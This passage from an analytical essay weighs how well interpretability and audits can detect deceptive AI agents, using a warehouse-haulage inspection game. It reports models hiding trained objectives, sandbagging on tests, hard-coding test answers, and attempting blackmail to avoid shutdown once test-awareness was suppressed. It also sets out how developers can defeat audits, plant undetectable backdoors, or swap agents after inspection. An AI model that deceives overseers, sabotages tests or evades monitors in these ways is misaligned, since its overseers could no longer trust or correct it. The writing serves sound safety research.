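Any estimate of a model's concealment cost $m$ is little more than a guess, but the warehouse can set $m$ to zero. In the haulage game, each extra unit of $m$ lowers the detection rate needed for separation by only about 3 percentage points, so ignoring it makes the requirement slightly too strict. Setting $m$ to zero is safe only if the warehouse measures $d$ on agents that are trying to hide.

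## Pricing and testing inspectable weights and activations

An agent can leave the real reason for a decision out of its chain of thought, but that reason still has to affect the computation that produces the decision. An observer might therefore prefer to inspect the network itself. A large model has billions of weights, fixed by training, and uses them to compute new activations for every token it reads or writes. If the haulier's agent raises its price because the warehouse sounds desperate, its activations must differ somehow from what they would have been if the warehouse had sounded calmer. The observer has to recognise that difference among a vast number of unlabelled values.

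Most researchers train an ordinary network first and try to interpret it afterwards. This doesn't affect the agent's performance, so $k$ consists of the expense of logging and the loss of secrecy. Others train the network from the start to have parts that are few and simple enough to follow. This raises $k$, because the agent gives up capability or uses more computing power, but it may make the network much easier for the observer to read.

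### Training a network to be readable

In an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others and the network can spread a single concept across all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and reduced the number allowed over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at each point in the network.

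The models were tiny by current standards. Most had eight layers, processed at most 256 tokens at a time and were trained only on Python code.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a quotation with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still perform the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. They called this part a circuit, counted the connections in it (the nonzero weights between its components), and averaged the counts over the tasks. When a sparse model and a dense one predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

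The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later component copies that information to where the text has to end. Freezing these parts badly damaged the model's performance on the task, while freezing the rest of the network did not.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. They reasoned that a long enough list would dilute this signal, and the complete model did start closing long lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This kind of legibility would be valuable to a warehouse operator, who wants to know what the haulier's agent would do in an untested situation.

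But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. They spent about a day on each circuit they explained, and the parts of the nesting circuit had around 1,500 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, and an inspector who has never seen the agent steal has no examples of theft.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and slow at picking out scattered ones. At a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to read but less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions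 of nonzero weights without losing readability. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones, and hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

This is far more than the monitorability tax on written reasoning. In the haulage game with $f=0.02$, a cooperative agent accepts inspection as long as $k$ is at most 9.4. If $k$ consisted only of computing costs, the haulier could afford a hundredfold increase only if its ordinary computing bill was below about 1% of the 10 that trust is worth, or about 0.1% for a thousandfold increase. A valuable enough contract might meet that condition. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has built a sparse model that can negotiate.

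A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines the surviving weights one at a time. A substantial fraction of them can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Because this approach starts from the weights rather than from a task, it could eventually help an inspector who does not know which behaviour to look for, but it does not reduce the amount of computation required.

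Gao and colleagues also tried leaving the dense network unchanged and training a sparse model alongside it, with translators between the activations of the two. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The result is preliminary, but they suggest training a sparse companion on a narrow subject such as deception. The haulier could then keep its fast agent, and most of the cost would move to whoever built the companion. The warehouse would have to trust that the translation preserved the part of the computation it cared about.

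### Whether readable models have to be worse

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that readable models need not be less accurate. For many prediction tasks, a large set of different models performs about equally well, and a set that large probably includes some that people can understand. For a lender predicting who will repay a loan, thousands of models might come within a percentage point of the best one, and one of them might be a scoring table that fits on a card.

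Leskelä's doubt was about general agents that have to compete, and the sparse transformers suggest that she and Rudin could both be right. Gao and colleagues found readable models that predicted code about as well as dense ones, as Rudin's argument would lead one to expect. But that argument concerns only whether an accurate, readable model exists. A haulier with faster rivals also has to care about how much such a model costs to find and how fast it runs.

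Leskelä also considers agents made of separate modules, each small enough to examine on its own. She suspects that an effective agent's abilities would not separate cleanly, and that it could use trustworthy-looking modules in underhanded ways. The haulier's agent might have one module that plans routes and another that prepares delivery papers. Even if an inspector found nothing wrong with either, the agent could use them together to send a load to the wrong depot.

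### How often audits find a planted secret

Nobody can yet read a capable network from end to end, so the detection rate has to come from experiments. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden property and another group tries to find it. In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), the model had learned to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and was then trained to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

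That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean $d$ is 0.75. All four teams examined the same model, so the game tested one deceptive agent four times. Even if the teams were four independent trials, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%. Researchers also can't repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, some by a weaker method and some by a stronger one. The investigator questions a model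 at length, then submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that collects many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that supplies the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
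| Conversation, plus a change to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools inspects the network's internals. They require more control than a chat window gives, but the haulier could grant that control without handing over the model's weights. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

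How a developer trained a model made an enormous difference. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the haulage game, inspection needs a $d$ of about 0.34 to deter imitation when $m$ is zero. If these success rates were detection rates, the inspection would work comfortably on the first group. On the second, a deceptive agent would expect to gain

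$$0.778 \times 15 - 0.222 \times 20 - 3 \approx 4.2.$$

The comparison is only rough. The investigator had to name the secret to succeed, while the warehouse only needs to detect that something is wrong, which may be easier. But the investigator could assume that every model had a secret and could make ten guesses.

The tools that look inside the network often produced good evidence, but the investigator made poor use of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. Sheshadri and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that each ideally stand for one concept, and found features about the format of programming competitions. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The investigator was a fairly small model, Anthropic's Claude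 Haiku 4.5, and the researchers think that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence.

These tools do better on other tests. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), it beats every other tool of this kind at extracting information that models have learned to hide. On two of three tests, it also matches or beats the best methods that do not look inside the network. On AuditBench, it was among the strongest of the internal tools, but well behind the best tools that only prompt the model in unusual ways. A tool can evidently work well on a fixed test yet add little to an investigation in which the investigator must choose where to use it.

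That limitation also applies to a result in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The researchers gave each of two models three hidden objectives, one at a time, including promoting an invented brand of dessert. Their method found internal features whose most typical contexts named the objective, and suppressing those features eliminated the promotion. But the method compared transcripts in which the model was already pursuing the objective with transcripts in which it was not, and a warehouse that already had a transcript of the theft would have little need for the features.

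It is also unclear how far these rates apply to an agent that became deceptive without anyone intending it, because all of these researchers implanted a narrow behaviour on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small and readable part of the network, so a tendency that developed across more of the network could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that results on implanted behaviours can vary greatly with the training details and may not carry over to natural ones.

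### Honest networks that look suspicious

Every AuditBench model has a secret, so the benchmark's success rates can't be used to estimate $f$. To estimate false alarms, auditors have to examine some innocent models without knowing which they are. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The red team could also give the models harmless quirks, such as using double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

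The blue team spent 160 hours on transcripts, prompting and probes (simple detectors that look for a pattern in the activations). It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. The probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the harmless quirks also triggered them. The team also found the probes' output hard to interpret and check, so it did not know how much to trust the probes when they contradicted the other evidence.

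In a second round, the blue team could retrain the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Retraining sometimes also improved the other models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Taylor and colleagues say that they tested too few models to estimate detection rates. Still, false alarms on all three innocent models are a poor sign. In the first haulage example, cooperative agents stop accepting inspection when the false-alarm rate $f$ exceeds about 23%. If the true rate were 23% and the verdicts were independent, the chance of accusing all three innocent models would be only about 1%.

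Inspection may produce fewer false alarms when it is voluntary. The red team designed its innocent models to look guilty, while an honest haulier would try to remove anything odd that might alarm an inspector before offering its agent. To do that, the haulier would need to know what alarms inspectors, and a dishonest haulier would find the same information useful.

The retraining result also suggests that a tester with open weights can measure a model's capability without finding out whether it was sandbagging, since retraining would remove any sandbagging. It's harder to see how the warehouse could use retraining to remove a plan to steal. A mathematics problem has a correct answer that the model can learn from, but an agent that plans to steal one load in January may already answer every question about honest trading perfectly, which would leave nothing to correct.

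### Reading words the model has not written

In the earlier example of a crude theft worth 12, the transcript looked innocent and the deceptive agent expected to gain about 8.4. If the warehouse could detect the intention in the agent's activations, catching only about 28% of such agents would be enough to make the theft unprofitable.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens that might help with this. For each layer of a network, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would alter the chance of the model producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later, and average this over a thousand varied texts. Applying the result to the activations at a given moment produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to use, whether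 or not it ever writes them.

They tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known test scenario. The model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage" and "threatening". It also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

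The researchers then suppressed the model's representations of words related to testing. The model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs with the suppression and in none of 180 ordinary runs.

The coding assistant that Kovařík and colleagues describe can pass any number of tests if it recognises them. An inspector with access to the activations may be able to interfere with that recognition, which may be the most valuable part of the work for an observer. However, an altered network is not quite the agent the warehouse will deal with, so its 7% blackmail rate does not predict how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

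The paper also comes close to comparing a deceptive network with a clean one. The researchers took a model at three stages of a training process that had made it misaligned, and a baseline model without that training. They gave all four the same 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" appeared near the top of the list. When they made each reply begin with "I" and read the activations at that point, the misaligned versions produced many such words and the baseline essentially none.

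One clean model is not enough to estimate $f$, and another of their examples shows how a false alarm could happen. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the list filled with "fake", "fraud" and "injection" because the model was detecting someone else's deception. Similarly, if the haulier's agent suspected that the warehouse had sent it a forged invoice, a count of deceptive words might flag the agent for suspecting fraud, so the inspector has to work out whose fraud the words refer to.

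The suspicious words are also hard to interpret because they were already common after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat at programming tasks, before any reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. At that stage, they might reflect an intention to cheat or just a strong association between programming and cheating. The lens found no signal in any of the four versions on requests unrelated to programming, so an inspector who tested only such requests would have passed every version.

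The researchers do not claim that all strategic thinking passes through these representations. A model can do a lot of routine processing without them, and the researchers suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might become routine in the same way. The lens also works only for single-token concepts, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

### What an inspection cannot certify

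The concealment cost $m$ depends on who does the concealing. An agent acting alone would have to control its own activations while doing its task. The Anthropic experiments suggest that current models have partial control over their activations. When asked, Sonnet 4.5 could keep the idea of introspection active while counting to five. But when a model was told not to think about something and did so anyway, the word "damn" appeared on its list.

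A developer can do much more to defeat an inspection. Both AuditBench and the sandbagging game indicate that a developer who tries can make inspection considerably less reliable. The developer also bears the cost of concealment only once, however many agents run on the same network. If concealment costs 400 and 200 deceptive agents share that cost, $m$ is only 2 for each.

In the worst case, detecting a backdoor in a model is infeasible in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers whether a bank could detect a backdoor in a loan-approval model that it paid an outside company to train. The backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever decision they want by changing an application very slightly. On ordinary applications, the model works as well as one without a backdoor.

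Whether a bank can detect a backdoor in a model that a company trained for it depends on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, a dishonest company can put a backdoor into any model, and the bank has no feasible way to find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. If the bank also has the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that detection is still infeasible for two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer. In these cases the company uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

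Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The results also concern models that sort inputs into categories, and the stronger result has not been proved for Transformers.

For the models it covers, though, the stronger result rules out a class of certificates. Any practical test, existing or not yet invented, that passes honestly trained networks must pass the backdoored ones almost exactly as often. In the notation of the haulage game, $d$ equals $f$ however skilled the inspector is, and the single-crossing condition fails when concealment is cheap.

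The backdoor result is a much weaker guide to ordinary failures. The backdoor requires a trainer who deliberately plants it and knows the relevant cryptography. It responds to inputs that almost never occur by chance and that only someone with the key can produce. When an agent has picked up a habit of deception in training, nobody designed its network to resist inspection, and the deception is useful to the agent only if it occurs in situations that actually come up. Auditors may therefore catch many such agents, even though they could never certify that a network from a hostile developer was safe.

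The result also means that the deceptive party may be the haulier, or whoever trained the network for it, rather than the agent. An agent with a backdoor could be entirely sincere until somebody used the key, so its network would reveal no bad intention. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer might prove that it followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers that the customer supplied or checked. This would take considerably more work than the training, and it does not suit a trainer whom the customer hires for its expertise. A deposit avoids this difficulty because the haulier loses it when the load disappears, whatever the inspection found.

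### Whether it is easier to inspect or to hide

Leskelä doubts that agents will be able to verify one another's intentions by looking inside. She points out that researchers cannot explain a worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram, and that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, even though the human brain is far larger. A more hopeful reply to her analysis suggests that scrutinising an advanced network may turn out to be easier than obfuscating intentions in it, perhaps without much information about how it was trained. The reply also questions the worm example because the wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, which is like knowing a network's architecture without its weights.

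An inspector with all of an AI agent's weights and activations can run the agent as many times as it likes and change one part to see what happens. The inspector can benefit from this access without understanding the numbers, by putting a copy of the agent in a situation where the agent would gain from betrayal and watching what it does. AuditBench supports this to some extent, since its best tools work by prompting the model in unusual ways.

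But the hopeful view is most plausible when the agent has to hide things by itself. The models in the Anthropic experiments had to do so, and the lens picked up much that they had not written. When a developer helps with the hiding, the evidence is against this view, and in the extreme case that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the inspector cannot find what is hidden. The haulier chooses or trains its own agent, so the warehouse has to consider both possibilities.

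Inspection is also better at finding deception than at ruling it out. Suppose that 70% of agents are cooperative, that all agents submit to an audit, and that the audit catches 22% of deceptive ones, as in the hardest AuditBench group. Suppose also that it wrongly flags only 2% of honest agents, which is a rather generous assumption. If the audit flags an agent, the probability that the agent is deceptive rises from 30% to about 83%. If it doesn't, the probability that the agent is cooperative rises only from 70% to just under 75%, which is not quite enough for the warehouse to trust it.

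A clean result can also be correct but misleading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI can learn a goal that leads it to behave as intended during training and testing but not after deployment. Suppose the haulier's agent has learned to keep its bargains because doing so has always been most profitable. An inspector would correctly find no plan to cheat, but the agent might form one as soon as cheating became more profitable.

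Bengio and colleagues would rather rely on AI that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. They propose using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely each of an agent's actions is to cause harm and blocks those that are too risky. With such a guardrail, the warehouse could check each release of goods and would depend much less on knowing the goals of the haulier's agent.

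## Setting up an inspection that deters imitation

### Why the observer stops inspecting

In the first haulage example, the inspection deters every deceptive agent, so the warehouse inspects only cooperative ones. It wrongly flags 14 of the 700 and turns them away, losing the 5 it would have gained from each deal. If each inspection also uses 0.5 worth of staff time and computing, the warehouse loses 420 in total.

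A warehouse that understood this would be tempted to trust every open agent without reading its reasoning. Deceptive agents that expected this would open their reasoning too, and gain 12 each. With 300 of them among 1,000 agents, the warehouse would lose 1 per agent on average and would want to start inspecting again. So the types separate only if the observer pays for inspections and acts on flags it believes are false, though it has no reason of its own to do either.

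*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the standard version of this problem, in which an individual decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to spend resources on an inspection. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize, so some inspections and some violations always occur.

The haulage game has a similar equilibrium. Suppose the warehouse inspects a share $s$ of open agents and trusts the rest unread. A deceptive agent is indifferent about imitating when

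$$15(1-s) + s(0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 20) - 3 = 0, \qquad s \approx 0.69.$$

The warehouse must also be indifferent about inspecting. If a share $x$ of open agents is deceptive, an inspection saves the warehouse 15 with probability $0.5x$, loses it 5 with probability $0.02(1-x)$, and costs 0.5 either way:

$$7.5x = 0.1(1-x) + 0.5, \qquad x \approx 0.08.$$

That means 60 of the 300 deceptive agents imitate, and the warehouse gains 2,600 from the whole population.

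A heavier penalty doesn't reduce the number of imitators when the observer can choose how often to inspect. If $L$ doubles from 20 to 40, the observer inspects only 44% of open agents, and 60 deceptive agents still imitate, because that number depends on the warehouse's costs and not on the deceptive agents' costs. Doubling $L$ looked worthwhile when the observer acted on every flag.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of AI training. One AI, the solver, answers questions and gains $\Omega$ from misbehaving. Another, the auditor, decides whether to check. An audited solver gets $r_A$ for a good answer and $r_M$ for a bad one. The auditor gets $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching misbehaviour, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

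$$p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}, \qquad p_{\text{good}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

Doubling the gap between $r_A$ and $r_M$ halves how often the auditor audits but leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged. To improve that behaviour, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. If the auditor gains 5 from a catch, loses 1 on every audit and loses another 3 on a false alarm, the solver behaves well half the time. Raising the gain from a catch to 13 increases this to three-quarters of the time.

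Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI systems in training will not necessarily settle at this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards during training. They tested this on a small coding model that could attempt a problem or decline it, with a second model looking for bugs. Wrong attempts fell from 62% of all samples to 29%, but stayed near 60% under every method with fixed rewards. However, they ran each method only once, and on a separate benchmark the model trained with adjusted rewards solved fewer problems than one trained with a simple fixed reward, because it declined so many.

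### Binding the observer to a rule

The warehouse does better if it can commit to an inspection rate and announce it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who can do this. The best rate to announce is the same as the equilibrium rate without commitment, but the other side now complies, and the inspector's payoff is higher.

In the haulage game, the warehouse would announce an inspection rate of 69%, or slightly more to be safe. No deceptive agent would then imitate, and the warehouse would gain about 3,200 instead of 2,600. Inspecting every open agent would bring it only 3,080. Random selection saves nearly a third of the inspections, but it does not solve the commitment problem. The warehouse that faced 60 imitators also inspected 69% of open agents at random, but nothing obliged it to continue.

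Paying for the season's inspections in advance is a partial remedy. The warehouse then saves nothing by skipping one, and the number of imitators falls from 60 to about 9. These remain because the warehouse is still tempted to let flagged agents through. To remove that temptation, it could sign a contract that makes it liable to other warehouses for ignoring a flag, and let an outsider check its records.

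The warehouse should have the haulier's agent log everything and only then choose which messages to read, using a random number that neither side controls. If the agent learns before it writes a message that nobody will read it, it can save its plotting for that message. With the later draw, the agent incurs the full capability cost $k$ on every message, while the warehouse reads only the messages it draws.

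### What to check, and how often

Reading whole transcripts takes a lot of work and leads to arguments about what a sentence meant. The warehouse could instead ask for a few definite claims, such as "this lorry is booked for Tuesday", and check some of them. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this kind of arrangement with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One played a trader who proposes a financial position, and the other played a risk manager who approves or rejects it.

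The trader knows whether it means to hedge (offset an existing risk) or to speculate, and how the position compares with agreed risk limits. About half of the cases are borderline, meaning genuine hedges that meet the limits but come within 8% of them. The trader sends only its proposal in one condition, and adds a short explanation and typed claims in the other. Typed claims are statements in a fixed format that a program can check, and here they cover the trader's intent, two risk measures and its confidence.

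With probability $q$, the risk manager audits the claims against the truth. The trader earns $V$ for an approval and loses $L$ if an audit exposes a violation. Bańka and Chudziak ran each setting with five random seeds and 200 episodes per seed.

Without claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of borderline proposals when there were no audits and none when it audited every time. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. Fewer than 1% of all approved proposals broke the limits in this comparison, and the share never rose much above 1% in later tests. At $q=0.3$, joint welfare (both agents' payoffs minus the cost of writing and auditing) was 1.61 per borderline episode with claims and 0.13 without them.

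There are two problems with Bańka and Chudziak's conclusion that the threat of an audit disciplines what the trader reports. First, the risk manager's rule tells it to reject borderline proposals that come without claims, so the gap between 9% and 96% partly reflects the rule. Second, approvals were just as high with no threat of an audit ($q=0$), and welfare was slightly higher there than at any audit rate from 0.3 up.

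Their own condition for deterrence gives a sharper test. If honest and misleading reports cost the same to write, misreporting doesn't pay when

$$p_{\text{detect}} \ge \frac{V}{V+L}.$$

An audit must take place before it can detect anything, so at $q=0.3$ the detection probability is at most 0.3.

| $V$ | $L$ | Detection needed | Most that $q=0.3$ allows | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
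|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, a trader that cared only about its payoff would have misreported, but the GPT-4.1 trader hardly ever got a bad proposal approved. The more likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 is disposed to fill in such forms truthfully, or that it never worked out that lying would raise its payoff. Bańka and Chudziak write that deception increased without audits when $V=2$ and $L=1$, but their tables give no figure for that case.

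About a fifth of the audits in these settings failed, but most of those failures must have been caused by something other than lies good enough to win approval. If a fifth of all proposals had contained such lies, the 70% that weren't audited would have pushed bad approvals to around 15%. An audit can also fail because a claim honestly reports a broken limit.

For the warehouse, the experiment is good evidence that checkable claims help honest agents get borderline deals approved, but poor evidence about agents that want to cheat. A better test would give the trader a strong motive to mislead, then raise $q$ from zero and see whether bad approvals drop near the predicted threshold.

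In the experiment, checking one claim at random did about as well as checking all four, which Bańka and Chudziak attribute to deterrence. But if a liar falsifies only one of the four claims, a single random check catches the lie at most a quarter of the time, even with an audit rate of 100%. Deterrence then requires $L$ to be at least three times $V$. A warehouse that can impose only small penalties should check every claim that would be profitable to falsify, and check the rest at random.

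### Who inspects

If the warehouse can't commit itself to inspecting, it can hire an inspector whose pay doesn't depend on finding cheats. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, constant auditing and constant good behaviour can be stable together only if an audit pays for itself even when the solver has done nothing wrong. A fee for each completed inspection meets this condition.

But an inspector who collects the same fee whatever the result has little reason to look hard. The warehouse could secretly add agents it knows to be deceptive to the queue and pay a bonus for catching them. The inspector would then have something to find even after real imitators had disappeared, and the warehouse would have a running estimate of $d$.

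The inspector might also take bribes. A guaranteed pass is worth 12 to a deceptive haulage agent, so the inspector has to expect to lose more than 12 by selling one. As Agarwal and colleagues recount, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 for paying law enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. If the inspector is an AI, the warehouse also has to consider whether the inspector has aims of its own.

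Bergemann and colleagues study an honest human who relies on a weak AI monitor to control a stronger AI. The monitor can see how biased the stronger AI is, perhaps by reading its chain of thought, but has a known bias itself. The human can let the monitor give only a yes or no, let it set limits on the stronger AI's actions, or let it design the stronger AI's rewards. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the stronger AI has either a bias of 0.3 or none. Their formulas then give the human these expected losses:

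| Chance that the stronger AI is biased | Yes or no | Limits | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.0100 |

A monitor with full control over rewards replaces the stronger AI's bias with its own, so the loss is the same in every row. This is worthwhile only when the stronger AI is often biased. If warehouses mostly deal with honest hauliers, a slightly unreliable inspector should have little power beyond approving or rejecting.

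Bergemann and colleagues also construct a fixed menu of reward schemes that removes both biases. If the monitor picks the wrong scheme for the stronger AI's bias, that AI will sometimes take an extreme action, and the monitor loses more from this than it could gain by steering the AI towards the monitor's own preference. The monitor therefore picks correctly, and the human only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias. But the construction only works if the monitor observes the stronger AI's bias perfectly and the stronger AI responds exactly to its rewards.

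### What should follow a flag

The penalty $L$ affects the observer's incentives as well as the agent's if the observer keeps it. Suppose the haulier posts a bond of 20 and the warehouse keeps it after a flag. Turning away an honest agent loses the warehouse a deal worth 5 but still earns it 15 overall, so it has an incentive to read transcripts uncharitably. If all the money goes elsewhere, the warehouse loses 5 whenever it acts on a false alarm, and will prefer to ignore flags. A share of 5 compensates it for the lost deal without rewarding it for inventing a flag. The other 15 can go to someone with no say in the verdict.

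Requiring a second inspection protects honest agents, but it can also remove the deterrent. If the warehouse rejects an agent only when two independent inspections both flag it, false alarms fall from 2% to 0.04%. But the detection rate also falls from 50% to 25%, below the 34% needed for separation. A deceptive agent would then expect to gain 3.25 by imitating.

The first inspection therefore has to flag agents much more readily than it would if used alone. Suppose it flags 80% of deceptive agents and 15% of cooperative ones, and a more careful reader confirms 80% of the flags on deceptive agents and 10% of those on cooperative agents. Together, the two steps flag 64% of deceptive agents and 1.5% of cooperative ones. The warehouse must also attach no consequences to the first flag. If other partners learn of it, cooperative agents suffer part of $L$ in 15% of cases.

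### Programs that read each other

Inspection is most complete in an open-source game, where each side's program reads the other's source code before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named the stable outcome of such a game, in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The observer's commitment problem disappears in this setting. A program that cooperates only if the other's code meets certain conditions has its response to the inspection written into it, so it cannot later abandon the check as wasteful. But a program can have full access to another's code and still misjudge it. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, defects against a cooperative program that differs by one comma, so its false-alarm rate for honest programs by other programmers is 100%.

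Language models can read code more flexibly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing names, and 84% after they scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. These scores do not show how often models mistook defectors for cooperators rather than the reverse, and no one had written the programs to fool a reader.

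The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their score. Each match lasted ten rounds of programming, and before each new round the agents saw the code their opponent had used in the previous one. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid can collect coins of their own colour or take the other player's coins, which lowers that player's score.

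Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, and only they made much use of feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead. Even so, they did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, partly because they wrote a lot of defensive code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which higher-scoring kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Full transparency therefore allowed cooperation to survive in one game, but it didn't select for cooperation in either.

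The programs also used their access to the opponent's code less over time. In the first round, many analysed that code as they ran. Later they relied mostly on how the opponent had behaved, although the agents writing the programs kept adapting to the code they had seen. Likewise, a warehouse with a long record of a haulier's conduct may seldom need to inspect the haulier's agent.

### Whether the inspected agent is the one that acts

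In these games the program that a player reads is the program that runs. A warehouse can't be sure of this, because the haulier could present a clean agent for inspection and send a different one to negotiate. In the haulage game, a deceptive agent that could do this would face only the 2% false-alarm rate. Its expected payoff would be about 11.3, so it would pay up to that much for a convincing substitute. Duclaux and colleagues found that even detailed knowledge of the other program cannot support cooperation in this situation, because a player can always swap in a different program that looks the same.

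The haulier could also inspect honestly and then retrain the agent, edit its instructions or connect it to a new tool. It could leave the model's weights unchanged and add a single line instructing the agent to release goods to another firm.

Finally, the agent may have arranged a theft before the inspection. Suppose it has scheduled a message that will send a driver to the wrong depot in January, and has since deleted its notes. An inspector could read every weight and every line of code and find no plan to steal anything. To catch this, the warehouse has to inspect what the agent has set in motion, including its scheduled tasks, its accounts and the other agents it can instruct.

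Hardware attestation gives the warehouse some assurance that the haulier is running the agent it inspected. A chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, including the model's weights if the system is set up to cover them, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. The warehouse compares this fingerprint with that of the agent it inspected. It can include a fresh random number in its request so that the haulier cannot reuse an old answer. If the software also signs its messages with a key that exists only inside the protected part of the chip, the warehouse can tell that a message came from that software.

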